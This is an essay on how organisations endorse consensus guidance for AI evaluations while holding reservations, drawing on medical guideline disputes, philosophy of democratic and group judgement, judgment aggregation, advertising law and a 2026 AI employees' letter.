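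It would probably be hard for the Evals-Consensus guidance to get a full endorsement under such a rule. Its systematic review collected advice, whereas a medical guideline panel would want studies of whether the advice works. The rule might be too strict for AI evaluation, where few such studies exist. Still, it distinguishes expert agreement on a practice from evidence supporting it, which a logo alone does not do.

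The AAFP also reviews each endorsement every five years, or sooner if new evidence warrants it, and may reaffirm, modify or withdraw it. Five years would be a very long time in AI evaluation, but any review date would help readers who find an organisation's logo on an old document and wonder whether the organisation still endorses it.

### Why an infectious disease society refused a sepsis guideline

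Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, run by two intensive care societies, publishes an international guideline on treating it. The Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA) was a sponsor of the 2012 edition and had a delegate on the writing team for the 2016 edition, but declined to endorse the 2016 edition. In *Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA) POSITION STATEMENT* (2017), the society's sepsis task force attributed this decision to a lack of agreement on specific recommendations about diagnosis and therapy.

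Winslow (2018), in *Why IDSA Did Not Support the Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, goes through the objections from the society's side.

| Subject | What the 2016 guideline recommended | What the society objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Antibiotics within one hour for suspected sepsis or septic shock | A fixed time suits patients in shock but not everyone else, and it was unclear when the hour starts |
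| Combination therapy | More than one antibiotic for sepsis and septic shock | Randomised trials had shown no benefit, and some combinations are toxic |
| Blood cultures | Drawing blood for testing through intravenous lines | The advice was vague about which lines to use and how to avoid contamination |
| Procalcitonin, a marker in the blood | Doctors "could" use it to decide when to stop antibiotics if there is little evidence of infection | Good evidence supported using it more widely |
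| Preventive antibiotics | No sustained course for patients whose inflammation has another cause | The wording seemed to permit shorter courses |
| Duration | 7–10 days of antibiotics | This is too long for some infections and too short for others |

The dispute over timing mattered most. As many as two in five patients admitted to intensive care with a diagnosis of sepsis turn out not to have an infection, so a strict one-hour rule means giving powerful antibiotics to many people who don't need them. This harms some of those patients and encourages resistant bacteria. But delay can kill a patient who does have sepsis. The society accepted this for severe infections but wanted doctors to have more time with other patients.

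The society thought the advice on combination therapy was wrong, the advice on blood cultures too vague and the advice on procalcitonin too timid. More careful wording might have resolved some of these objections. Henry Masur, a member of the task force, told Contagion for *Updated Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines Not Endorsed by IDSA* (2017) that the other organisations had deadlines to meet and the parties couldn't reach consensus in time. Winslow adds that many in the society also had serious concerns about the advice on intravenous fluids, but they left these concerns out of the published statement.

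Although the society refused to endorse the guidance, it commended the campaign's efforts to improve treatment, as Healio (2018) reported, and Masur described "fundamental agreement" on most of the science. They disagreed about how to diagnose and treat the infection itself, which is the society's speciality. Readers would naturally have taken an infectious disease society's name as support for the advice on antibiotics, which it disputed. The subject of the disagreement makes the refusal easier to understand than the number of disputed recommendations does.

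Ten years later, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) listed the society among 24 sponsoring societies that endorsed the 2026 edition, and Masur was one of the authors. In *Key Updates for the 2026 Adult Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines*, a podcast from the US intensive care society SCCM, Massimo Antonelli said that the authors had paid great attention to consistency with antibiotic stewardship, which means using antibiotics only where they help. The earlier refusal may have contributed to this, though a decade of new research probably did too.

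One of the 24 societies, the European Society of Clinical Microbiology and Infectious Diseases, qualified its support. It endorsed the guideline "with recognition that" successful implementation requires hospitals to coordinate sepsis treatment with antibiotic stewardship. This is closer to an instruction on how to use the guideline than to a reservation, because it doesn't name anything the society rejects. The society got it printed in the list of endorsers, where readers will see it.

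The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP, 2026) refused to endorse the same edition, although it had representatives in some of the writing groups. The college thought that the guideline gave too little attention to the harm that aggressive fluids and antibiotics can do, and that the separate guidelines for adults and children conflicted. It also objected to the campaign's governance, which it said was made up only of critical care physicians. The college thus disputed both the effort and the results, whereas the infectious disease society had praised the effort in 2017 and disputed only the results. Several other emergency medicine societies are among the 24 endorsers.

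### CoARA's endorsement procedure

The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) consists of organisations that have committed to changing how they evaluate research and researchers. Its working groups produce guidelines, toolkits and reports, and members need to know which of these the coalition supports. CoARA's *Endorsement Framework Process Overview* (2025) sets out a procedure that depends on the type of document.

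Documents that members can act on, such as guidelines and tools, go through the fuller procedure. The nominating group submits a form, and the coalition's secretariat and steering board check that the document belongs in this category. The group then organises a 30-day consultation and revises the text. The steering board gives its own feedback, checks whether the group has taken the comments into account, and makes the final decision. An endorsed document goes into the coalition's toolbox with a badge.

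Evidence reviews, such as surveys, reports on pilots and conference summaries, need only the consultation and the revision. The steering board doesn't review their content, and they go into a library without a badge. This makes sense because endorsing a guideline means encouraging people to use it, while a survey mainly needs to be accurate.

One weakness of the procedure is that the nominating group chooses whom to consult and can consult them before submitting anything, so it could ask mostly people who already agree with it. The steering board's review offsets this for guidelines and tools but not for evidence reviews. Another weakness is that CoARA also describes evidence reviews as "community endorsed", even though a few invited reviewers may be the only people who commented. A reader who sees "endorsed" on two CoARA documents has to look for the badge to know whether the board supports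 both.

### Disclaimers of authorship and attendance

AI policy papers, by contrast, often list many authors, and readers may assume that all of them agree with everything in the paper. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) has 24 authors and states near the beginning that authorship "does not imply agreement with every point". It makes recommendations about which institutions should assess AI risks, and two dozen specialists would be unlikely to agree completely on that subject.

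People who only attended a meeting have an even weaker connection to the resulting document. In December 2024 Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, held a closed workshop on testing in Singapore with the AI Verify Foundation. More than 20 researchers and professionals took part. The published summary reflects "some common views", but readers should not take it as the participants' endorsement of the whole. The organisers also don't attribute contributions to individuals, so readers can't tell who held which view.

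Such disclaimers are honest and probably necessary. Without them, anyone who disagreed with one paragraph would have to leave the author list or hold up publication, and the remaining authors would be a less varied group. But readers learn only that the 24 authors may disagree, not whether any disagreement is over a footnote or the main proposal.

A reservation is more useful because it identifies a specific objection. Pouget and colleagues mention that Ireland's representative on an advisory panel published a short dissent saying that the interim International AI Safety Report was too negative in tone. Readers could then read the report and decide whether they agreed. A large group of authors could similarly add a short note listing the recommendations that some of them rejected, without giving names.

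### When the endorser rejects the central recommendation

Suppose an expert panel publishes 27 recommendations intended to let outsiders trust the results of AI evaluations. Most concern record-keeping and reporting, but the central one is that developers should let an independent evaluator check their results. A company announces that it endorses the document with one reservation, about independent checks. It has accepted 26 of the 27 recommendations, or 96%, but not the central one.

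The percentage is misleading because the other recommendations depend on the missing one. Outsiders have little reason to trust a company's records, however good, if nobody independent sees them. One way to tell whether a recommendation is central is to ask whether the rest would still achieve the document's purpose without it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties similarly bars states from attaching reservations that are incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose.

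How central a piece of advice is can also depend on who is endorsing the guidance. The advice on antibiotics was only part of the sepsis guideline, but doctors would most want an infectious disease society's opinion on that part. Similarly, if a data protection authority endorsed guidance on AI evaluations except for the advice on personal data, it would be withholding its opinion on the one subject where that opinion carries special weight.

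The company's announcement isn't false, since it states the reservation, but "endorses" is a poor description of the company's position because it doesn't support the whole document. The company could accurately say that it endorses the 26 recommendations specifically, or the way the panel worked. If it finds the document useful but rejects its main idea, it could welcome the document or affirm its value, as a medical society might.

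The organisers may not offer these options. If they only publish a list of endorsers, the company's reservation won't appear, and readers will assume that it accepts independent checks. The company should then decline and publish its reasons, as the infectious disease society did. People who see only the list won't learn that the company agrees with most of the recommendations, but they also won't think it supports the one it rejects.

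## Whether one can endorse a process and reject some of its results

A critic might say that the laboratory with two objections has no coherent position to express. The critic's argument has three premises:

1. To endorse guidance is to say that people should follow it.
2. To follow guidance is to follow every recommendation in it.
3. To reject a recommendation is to say that people should not follow it.

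If all three are true, anyone who endorses guidance and rejects one of its recommendations is saying that people both should and should not follow that recommendation.

An organisation that states a reservation about a recommendation avoids the contradiction, because its endorsement doesn't cover that recommendation. Someone who recommends a cookbook but warns against one recipe hasn't contradicted herself. The case is harder when an organisation believes some recommendations are mistaken but endorses the guidance without exceptions, because it thinks the panel's decision should stand. Philosophers have argued about a similar problem in democracy since 1962.

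### Wollheim's paradox of democracy

The British philosopher Richard Wollheim described a citizen who supports democracy and loses a vote. Hansson (1993) recounts in *A Resolution of Wollheim's Paradox* that Wollheim called the procedure the "democratic machine" and asked how the citizen could accept its choice while still thinking another policy better. González-Ricoy sets out the problem in four steps in *Democratic Legitimacy and the Paradox of Persisting Opposition*. The citizen believes that policy A ought to be enacted. As a democrat, she also believes that whatever policy the majority chooses ought to be enacted. The majority chooses policy B, which is incompatible with A. So she must also believe that B ought to be enacted.

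The paradox doesn't depend on voting. González-Ricoy notes that it also arises for someone who thinks the policy chosen by experts, the Pope or a lottery should be enacted. An organisation that defers to a Delphi panel is in the same position as the citizen.

One reply is that the citizen changes her mind when she sees the result, because she wanted A only if most people agreed. González-Ricoy tests this with Mary, who distrusts her own taste and votes for whatever dish she expects her friends to order. This works as long as some of the friends know what they want, but if they all vote as Mary does, nothing settles what they will eat. A Delphi panel also depends on independent judgement, since the group's ratings are worth seeing only if enough panellists formed their own. The reply also doesn't help with the puzzling case, in which people still think the majority is wrong after the vote.

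Another reply treats democracy purely as a means to good policies. Donald Weiss argued that the citizen can believe both that A ought to be enacted and that people ought to obey B, because obeying the law has good consequences. González-Ricoy objects that this evades the paradox, which is about what ought to be enacted. He adds that many citizens would not impose their own policy even if they had the power, and cites social psychology research finding that people judge authorities largely by whether their procedures are fair. But Weiss's reply suits voluntary guidance better than it suits democracy. A laboratory may well think shared testing practices do enough good to be worth following even where one of them is second-best.

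Ross Harrison compared the citizen to someone whose principles clash, such as a person who can save a life only by lying. She can hold both principles without being confused, although she can't act on both. González-Ricoy objects that truthfulness and saving lives both bear directly on what that person should do, whereas the citizen's two beliefs answer different questions. Her belief that A ought to be enacted answers the question of which policy is just, and her belief that B ought to be enacted answers the question of what everyone should do, given that they disagree about which policy is just. *Wollheim's paradox of democracy* (*Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, 1967) had already suggested this solution, and Jeremy Waldron later developed it.

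González-Ricoy's example is the military coup that removed Egypt's elected president, Mohamed Morsi, in 2013. Some of the people who protested against the coup may have disliked Morsi's policies and still thought, without contradicting themselves, he should stay in office because he had won the election.

The laboratory can reason the same way about the single report template. When its staff say the template is too rigid, they are judging which format is best. They can still say that evaluators should use it, because evaluators disagree about formats and readers want comparable reports. Rejecting a recommendation therefore doesn't always mean telling people not to follow it, so the critic's third premise is false as a general claim.

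This shows only that the laboratory's position is consistent. The laboratory also needs a reason to let the panel's decision stand. González-Ricoy gives three reasons for citizens to accept a majority decision they oppose: their fellow citizens disagree with them reasonably, overruling those citizens for their own good would be paternalistic, and a people has some right to make its own mistakes. Experts can disagree reasonably too, but the other two reasons rest on the value of a people governing itself, and a panel of evaluation specialists is not a self-governing people. González-Ricoy also limits his argument to decisions that affect only the community that makes them, whereas a badly designed AI evaluation can harm people who had no say in it.

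### Why an expert panel's decision should count

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedure by whether a right result exists independently of the procedure and whether the procedure is sure to reach it.

| Kind of procedure | Is there an independent right result? | Does the procedure guarantee it? | Rawls's example |
|---|---|---|---|
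| Perfect | Yes | Yes | One person cuts a cake and takes the last slice, so she cuts equal slices |
| Imperfect | Yes | No | A criminal trial, which can convict an innocent person |
| Pure | No | A fair procedure makes its result fair | Gambling on fair terms, where any distribution of winnings is fair |

An expert panel is mostly an imperfect procedure. Whether pilot runs catch faulty tests doesn't depend on what the panel decides, so the panel can be wrong about it. A few recommendations come closer to the pure kind. If two report layouts are equally good, neither is the right one until evaluators choose it, and the choice only has to be fair. The laboratory's objection to publishing certain material clearly concerns a question of the imperfect kind, because the material either helps people reproduce a dangerous capability or it doesn't.

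Anyone who endorses an imperfect procedure should expect it to produce some wrong results. A lawyer can consistently support trial by jury and believe that a jury convicted an innocent client, because her support should not rest on the belief that juries never make mistakes.

But we still need a reason to respect a wrong verdict, and the fairness of the procedure is one. *Voting Theory and Fair Division*, a set of slides for a Stanford course, describes proceduralist justifications as ones that identify ideals any procedure for collective decisions should meet. Fairness isn't enough for advice on testing, though. Drawing recommendations from a hat would give every proposal an equal chance, but nobody should base an evaluation on the result.

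*Democratic Authority* (2008), by the American political philosopher David Estlund, offers a better model. Estlund argues that democratic decisions have authority partly because the procedure tends to get things right, within the limits of what all qualified points of view can accept. Because the authority comes from the procedure's general reliability, it extends to mistaken decisions. Estlund also warns that knowing better doesn't in itself give someone authority over others. An expert panel has no right to obedience, and it doesn't claim one when it issues voluntary guidance. But the panel's reliability can give the laboratory a reason to follow a recommendation it doubts.

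The strength of this reason depends on how reliable the laboratory is on the same question. Suppose a panel answers 90% of yes-or-no questions about testing correctly, the laboratory's staff answer 80% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the panel is right on 18% of questions (0.9 × 0.2), and only the staff are right on 8% (0.1 × 0.8). When the two disagree, the panel is therefore right 18 times out of 26, or 69% of the time, so the staff should usually defer to the panel.

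Now suppose the question falls within the laboratory's speciality, where its staff are right 95% of the time. The panel alone is right on 4.5% of such questions and the staff alone on 9.5%, so the panel is right in only 32% of the disagreements. The infectious disease society's refusal to defer on antibiotics makes sense for the same reason. But organisations tend to overrate their own judgement, particularly when a recommendation would cost them money, so a laboratory that claims special knowledge should be able to say what it knows that the panel didn't.

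### Believing a recommendation and accepting it

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's 1992 distinction between belief and acceptance helps to separate the laboratory's two objections. In his sense, to believe a claim is to be disposed to feel that it is true, while to accept it is to adopt a policy of reasoning and acting from it in a given setting, "whether or not one feels it to be true". Bright, Dang and Heesen (2017), in *A Role for Judgment Aggregation in Coauthoring Scientific Papers*, quote this definition and describe how K. Brad Wray applied it to groups. Wray argued that belief is involuntary, whereas groups often adopt views voluntarily to achieve practical goals, so what people call a group's beliefs are things it accepts.

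An engineer may think a building code requires thicker beams than are needed for safety. She designs to the code anyway, because inspectors, contractors and insurers all work from it. She accepts the figure without believing it is right, and she can still honestly say that engineers should follow the code.

The laboratory's staff can fill in the single template, work around its rigidity and perhaps argue for a better one at the next revision. An endorsement without exceptions would be honest on this point, because the laboratory does support evaluators using the template.

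The recommendation to publish the dangerous material is different. Accepting it would mean publishing the material, which the laboratory refuses to do and thinks other testers shouldn't do either. The critic is therefore right that rejecting this recommendation means telling people not to follow it. An unqualified endorsement would contradict the laboratory's view, so the laboratory needs to state a reservation. In practice, whether an endorser needs a reservation depends on whether it would follow a recommendation it thinks is wrong and would want others to follow it too.

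### Expecting mistakes in a long list

An organisation can also agree with each recommendation in the guidance it endorses and still doubt that all of them are correct. D. C. Makinson described this puzzle, the preface paradox, in 1965. A writer has good reason to believe every statement in her long book. But she has found errors in all the similar books she has written, so she says in the preface that this one must contain errors too. Each of her beliefs seems reasonable, yet they can't all be true.

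The arithmetic explains why her caution is sensible. If an endorser has confidence *p* in each of *n* independent recommendations, the chance that all of them are right is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. The expected number of mistakes is *n*(1 − *p*). For a list of 27, the length of the Evals-Consensus guidance, the results are:

| Confidence in each recommendation | Chance that all 27 are right | Expected number of mistakes |
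|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25% | 1.35 |
| 99% | 76% | 0.27 |
| 99.8% | 95% | 0.05 |

If an organisation is 95% sure of each of the 27 recommendations, the chance that all of them are right is only 25%, and it should expect one or two to be wrong. To be 95% sure of the whole list, it would need 99.8% confidence in each item, which few people could honestly claim about a young science. If it also endorses the 73 agreed sub-items, the list grows to 100, and even 99% confidence in each gives only a 37% chance that all are right.

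These figures assume that the recommendations are independent, so that finding a mistake in one gives the endorser no reason to doubt the others. But many recommendations probably rest on shared assumptions, for example that a model behaves in tests roughly as it does in use. Suppose an endorser is 96% sure of such an assumption. If it is true, each recommendation has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the rest. If it is false, they are all wrong. The endorser's confidence in each recommendation is still about 95% (0.96 × 0.99), but the chance that all 27 are right rises to 73% (0.96 × 0.76). If the recommendations were always either all right or all wrong, that chance would be 95%.

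Dependence can also lower the chance that all the recommendations are right. If a trustworthy reviewer reports that exactly one of the 27 rests on a misread study, but doesn't say which, each recommendation is still 96% likely to be right, but the chance that all of them are right is zero.

The expected number of mistakes, by contrast, depends only on the confidence in each recommendation. With 95% confidence it is 1.35, whether the mistakes are independent or all occur together. If the recommendations share assumptions, the list will more often contain no mistakes but will occasionally be wrong throughout. An endorser with limited time should therefore check the assumptions that many recommendations share before the details of any one.

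Philosophers disagree about what the preface paradox shows. Some replace all-or-nothing belief with degrees of confidence, which removes the contradiction, because one can consistently be 95% sure of each item and 25% sure of the whole list. Others keep ordinary belief but deny that someone who believes each statement must also believe that they are all true. On either view, an organisation can support every recommendation without claiming that the document contains no mistakes. ALTER, which helped to produce the Evals-Consensus guidance, does not present the results as a final answer to what evaluations should look like.

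The paradox doesn't excuse specific objections, though. Makinson's author can't say which statement is wrong, whereas the laboratory can name the two recommendations it rejects and has to defend each objection. The same arithmetic shows how many objections are compatible with trusting the process. If each recommendation independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance of at least two mistakes in a list of 27 is 39%, so the laboratory's two objections are unremarkable. The chance of five or more is about 1%, so an organisation that rejected ten could hardly still say it considered the process that reliable.

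### Documents that no single organisation fully accepts

The critic's second premise, that following guidance means following all of it, causes a further problem when a group writes the guidance. Suppose three organisations vote on three recommendations, and each recommendation passes if at least two accept it.

| | Run a pilot | Use one template | Publish transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
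| University | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Ministry | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Result | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Each of the three recommendations passes with the support of two-thirds of the group, but no organisation accepts all three. If organisations had to agree with every recommendation to endorse the document, none could endorse it, even though each accepts two of the three.

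A large panel can have the same problem even when agreement is much higher. If 90% of a 121-person panel accepted each of 27 recommendations, and objections to different recommendations were unrelated, only about seven people (6%) would accept the whole list. Real objections tend to cluster, since someone who dislikes one reporting requirement probably dislikes others, so the true number would be higher, but it could still be a small part of the panel.

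The group can even contradict itself when the statements are logically connected. Suppose the three organisations consider a factual claim, that the transcripts of a test contain hazardous details, and a rule, that nobody should publish transcripts containing such details. The company accepts both, and so concludes that nobody should publish these transcripts. The university accepts only the factual claim and the ministry accepts only the rule, so they both reject that conclusion. The factual claim and the rule each have majority support, but a majority rejects what follows from them, even though each organisation is consistent.

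This kind of problem belongs to judgment aggregation, which Grossi and Pigozzi (2014), in *Judgment Aggregation*, define as a mathematical theory of how individual opinions on logically connected issues can, or cannot, be combined into one collective stance. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the difficulty isn't peculiar to majority voting. As Bright and colleagues explain, no method of combining judgements on connected statements can meet all of these conditions:

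- It reaches a verdict on every statement.
- It never contradicts itself.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- It treats every statement by the same standard.
- It works for any combination of consistent individual views.

A higher threshold can prevent the contradiction but may leave gaps in the guidance. Suppose the factual claim, the rule and the denial of the conclusion each needed the support of more than two-thirds of the members. For all three to pass, fewer than a third could oppose each, so at least one member would have to support all three, which nobody with consistent views can do. But the group might accept the factual claim and the rule without reaching a verdict on the conclusion. Readers could then find two recommendations that plainly imply a third, which the guidance doesn't make.

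### Whether co-authors must agree with every claim

Bright and colleagues apply this theory to scientific papers. They separate what a group believes from what it reports, and argue that co-authors should include a claim when a majority of them supports it. If the claims with majority support contradict one another, the co-authors should publish nothing. Bright and colleagues base this argument on norms that scientists say they accept. One is to judge claims without regard to who makes them, which supports giving authors equal votes. Another is to leave every claim open to scrutiny, which supports holding all claims to the same standard. Under the majority rule, a scientist may sign a paper that contains statements she rejects.

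The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors seems to want more. Its 2013 recommendations said that members of an author group should have "full confidence in the accuracy and integrity" of one another's work. Bright and colleagues read this as a demand for unanimity and consider it unrealistic, especially for large teams whose members can't check work outside their own specialities. That reading may be too strong, since an author can trust a colleague's work and still draw a different conclusion from it.

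Practice varies. When physicists at Fermilab, an American particle physics laboratory, reported possible signs of unknown particles in 2008, nearly a third of the roughly 600 scientists involved refused to sign. They evidently thought signing would associate them with the result. The biologist Richard Lewontin published a paper with Stephen Jay Gould in 1979, but said he didn't completely agree with its more polemical parts. Under the majority rule Lewontin shouldn't have signed, because a majority of two authors means both. Bright, Dang and Heesen follow their own rule and state that at least two of the three support every proposition in their paper.

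Their argument doesn't transfer directly to guidance. They exclude conferences that make policy recommendations, where they think different norms may apply, and they discuss authors who had a say in the text. An outside endorser had no say, which could make the demand for full agreement look even less reasonable. But readers also have more reason to infer agreement from an endorsement. An author's name may be on a paper because she did the work, whereas an endorser's name is on a document only because the organisation chose to support it.

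The majority rule is still a useful minimum for guidance. If most of the panel doesn't support a recommendation, the organisers can hardly present it as the panel's advice, and an organisation that endorses the process would be deferring to a decision the panel never made. A threshold that counts support in only some groups of panellists may not guarantee a majority of the whole panel.

Dang and Bright (2021) go further in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, arguing that scientists may properly publish main results they don't believe. Even if this is right for research papers, which other researchers can test and criticise, it would be a poor rule for guidance. An evaluator who follows a recommendation usually wants to get on with a test, and may reasonably assume that the people who recommended the practice thought it was good.

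### Whether endorsing a process says anything

So the critic's argument fails, but there is a more serious objection. If an organisation can endorse a process while rejecting some of its results, its endorsement seems compatible with any results. The laboratory would have signed whether the panel had recommended pilots or advised against them. We therefore seem unable to infer from its signature what it thinks of pilots, or of anything else in the guidance.

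The first part of the objection is largely true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The claim that a thermometer is accurate is compatible with any reading, but someone who believes it can learn the temperature by looking at the thermometer. Similarly, if a laboratory with relevant expertise judges a panel's process reliable, outsiders have more reason to trust each of the panel's recommendations, including those the laboratory never examined.

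This reply works only if the laboratory would refuse to endorse some processes, since an endorsement given to every process carries no information about any of them. The laboratory should be able to say what would have made it refuse, such as a panel drawn from one company's staff, or organisers who chose the consensus threshold after seeing the ratings. If it can't, it is probably endorsing the cause of better evaluations rather than this process, and the objection applies in full.

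Endorsing a process doesn't mean accepting every result either. González-Ricoy describes his reasons for respecting majority decisions as *pro tanto*, meaning that other reasons can outweigh them, for instance when a decision is a gross moral mistake. If a panel recommended publishing working instructions for a biological weapon, any responsible endorser would withdraw its support, however well the organisers had run the study. The endorser is then judging the result, and a critic could object that the process therefore makes no difference. But it does make a difference in ordinary disagreements. Because of how the panel reached its decision, the laboratory follows a template it dislikes, and it would need a much stronger objection to refuse.

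The objection has some force against an endorser that does not change its own conduct. According to the AI Evaluation Digest, the Evals-Consensus guidance recommends that practitioners adopt shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations. A laboratory that runs evaluations and supports the use of this guidance is supporting a change to its own practices. If it then ignores the guidance without explanation, outsiders may reasonably doubt that its support meant anything.

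DORA, the Declaration on Research Assessment, has dealt with part of this problem. It used to approve an organisation's signature on the expectation that a public statement would follow, but since January 2025 it has required the statement at signing. Outsiders can compare the statement with the organisation's behaviour, although DORA doesn't act on private complaints that a signatory is failing to uphold the principles.

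### What gives an endorsement content

An endorser should be able to state its reasons for trusting the process. For a Delphi study these might include a varied panel, a threshold set in advance, published reasons for dissent and ratings broken down by group. Some reasons should concern accuracy as well as fairness, because a fair procedure can still be a poor way to find out which tests work. The best evidence would be a record of past recommendations that later proved sound, but new panels don't have one, so an organisation should claim less when it endorses a first edition than when it endorses a fifth.

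An organisation that endorses a process but rejects some of its results should have few exceptions and publish them. Judging by the figures for mistakes in a list of 27, a long list of exceptions undermines the claim that the process is reliable. Even one exception is too many if it concerns the central recommendation.

The organisation should also follow the guidance by default, or explain publicly why it hasn't. This "comply or explain" rule is familiar from corporate governance. It lets the organisation skip a recommended pilot that would be wasteful, such as one before a quick internal check, as long as it gives a reason each time. The claim that the endorsement is compatible with anything would then be false, because silently ignoring a recommendation would breach it. An endorser that runs no evaluations, such as a funder, can apply the same default to the work it pays for.

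The laboratory with two objections could meet all of these conditions in a short statement. It could say that it has examined how the organisers recruited the panel and set the thresholds, and considers the process sound. It would follow the guidance in its own evaluations and publish a reason whenever it did not. It would use the single template, although it considers the format too rigid and will propose changes at the next revision. It would not publish material it believes helps people reproduce a dangerous capability, and would ask other evaluators not to publish it either.

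## Who speaks for a company, a university or a government body

A statement like the laboratory's is evidence about the laboratory only if the laboratory itself made it. Its head of testing could write a sincere endorsement without the chief executive ever having heard of the guidance, and readers would still see the company's name on it. To know whose endorsement it is, they would have to know who approved it and on what authority.

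### When a judgement belongs to a group

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert has argued since the 1980s, most fully in *On Social Facts* (1989), that a group's view need not be what most of its members think. She imagines a poetry group whose members discuss a poem and agree on an interpretation. Several of them may privately prefer another one. But if a member contradicts the agreed interpretation without adding "personally", the others can fairly complain, because the group has settled the matter.

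Gilbert explains group belief through joint commitment. Each member openly shows that she is ready to be committed together with the others, and they all know that everyone has done so. They are then committed to believing a claim as a body, which means speaking and acting, as far as they can, like a single person who believed it. A member cannot cancel the commitment alone, but she does not have to believe the claim herself. A group's view can therefore differ from what most of its members privately think, as it can on Wray's account.

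When an employee writes "we", it is often unclear whether they mean their colleagues or the organisation. After a colleague resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about AI companies, Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added that he personally put the chance above 10% within a decade, Fortune (2026) reported. He might have meant that many of his colleagues believe this, or that Anthropic holds this view as a company. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, avoided the ambiguity by stating that he was posting in a personal capacity.

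A company with thousands of employees can't settle every question as a poetry group does. On Gilbert's account, members can instead jointly commit to treating the decisions of a person or committee as the group's own. The chief executive's decision then commits even employees who have never heard of it. The account fits a club better than a company, since many employees go along with the chief executive mainly because of their contracts. But it points to the right question about the laboratory's endorsement, which is whether the company had given the person who signed it the power to decide the matter.

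### A practical test from advertising law

The US Federal Trade Commission has dealt with the same problem in advertisements. Its rules on endorsements by organisations are in section 255.4 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023). They are based on the public's assumption that an organisation has more experience than any one member and is less subject to personal quirks. An organisation must therefore decide on its endorsements in a way that ensures they fairly reflect its "collective judgment".

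An organisation that an advertiser presents as expert must also rely on people it recognises as experts, or on suitable standards it had already adopted. The commission gives the example of a chiropractic association that endorses a mattress. Consumers would expect chiropractors to know about mattresses, so the association needs an expert evaluation of the mattress, or proof that the mattress meets standards the association wrote for mattresses in general and did not design around the advertised one.

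The advertising test is stricter than Gilbert's account in one respect. On Gilbert's account, if a company has authorised its chief executive to speak for it and she endorses guidance on a whim, the company is committed, because she used a power it gave her. But her endorsement would fail the advertising test, because a whim hardly reflects the organisation's collective judgement. The test doesn't require unanimity, a vote or the approval of any particular body.

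The commission can act against advertisers who misrepresent an endorsement, but its rules would rarely apply directly to the Evals-Consensus guidance, because nobody is selling it. They are still a sensible standard for it. To meet that standard, the laboratory would need to have its testing staff examine the guidance, give the people who would have to carry it out a chance to object, and then have someone with authority approve the endorsement. An endorsement may fall short if a head of testing signs alone, without the authority to do so, or if a communications department has the authority but signs without the expertise, because the project sounds worthy.

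*Certifications and seals of approval*, a section of the commission's environmental marketing guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations, states that a marketer's use of an organisation's name, logo or seal may itself be an endorsement. Readers of consensus guidance would probably take a row of company logos to mean that the companies had approved the document, even if the organisers had collected the logos from enthusiastic employees.

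### Chief executives who sign without their boards

The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, stated in 1997 that corporations exist principally to serve their shareholders. In August 2019 it published a new statement, in which 181 chief executives committed to leading their companies for the benefit of customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Since this commitment was about their companies, it is reasonable to ask whether the companies had agreed to it.

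Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School asked the companies who had been the highest-level decision-maker to approve the signature. Of the 48 companies that replied, only one said its board of directors had approved the decision, and the other 47 said theirs had not (Bebchuk and Tallarita 2020, *‘Stakeholder’ Capitalism Seems Mostly for Show*). Most of the companies didn't reply, but probably few of their boards had voted for the statement, because a company whose board had done so would have had good reason to say so.

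Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that the chief executives didn't expect the statement to change much. According to a summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2020), this conclusion rests on the theory that chief executives take major changes to their boards, so if they didn't take this one, they can't have considered it major. A chief executive might reply that her company already treated its employees and suppliers well, so the board had nothing to approve. To test this, Bebchuk and Tallarita looked at corporate governance guidelines, which boards do approve, and found that most still put shareholders first.

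An endorsement should come from the level of the organisation that would have to approve doing what the guidance recommends. The head of testing can change how her team documents its work, so she can endorse advice on documentation. If the guidance also asks companies to give outside evaluators access to unreleased models, she will need approval from people who can grant that access. Requiring a board vote for every endorsement would be excessive, because directors oversee a company's purpose and its largest risks, and few could judge whether evaluators should report the settings they used in a test.

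### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The letter is a political request rather than consensus guidance, but it shows how easily readers can confuse the support of individuals with that of their companies. The letter's site, Pacing the Frontier (2026), presents it as a statement from employees and lists each signatory's employer and often their job title.

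The numbers by company come from a copy of the site's list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). The copy dates from 28 July, the day the letter appeared, and lists 1,134 signatories.

| Employer | Signatories | Share of the list | The company's own response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | Supported the petition by name |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | Supported the aim without naming the petition |
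| Google | 191 | 17% | Had not responded when CNN published its story |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | Declined to comment |
| Others | 18 | 2% | |

The letter's site soon listed 1,171 signatories, and Willison later quoted 1,324, so the numbers for each company cover only the first day.

Anthropic endorsed the letter as a company. Its statement, which the blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces, begins "We support this petition" and mentions that the chief executive and several co-founders had signed. OpenAI wrote that the world may at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to contribute to work on the tools for doing so, but its statement doesn't mention the letter. The blog post counts both companies as endorsers, although OpenAI endorsed only the letter's aim.

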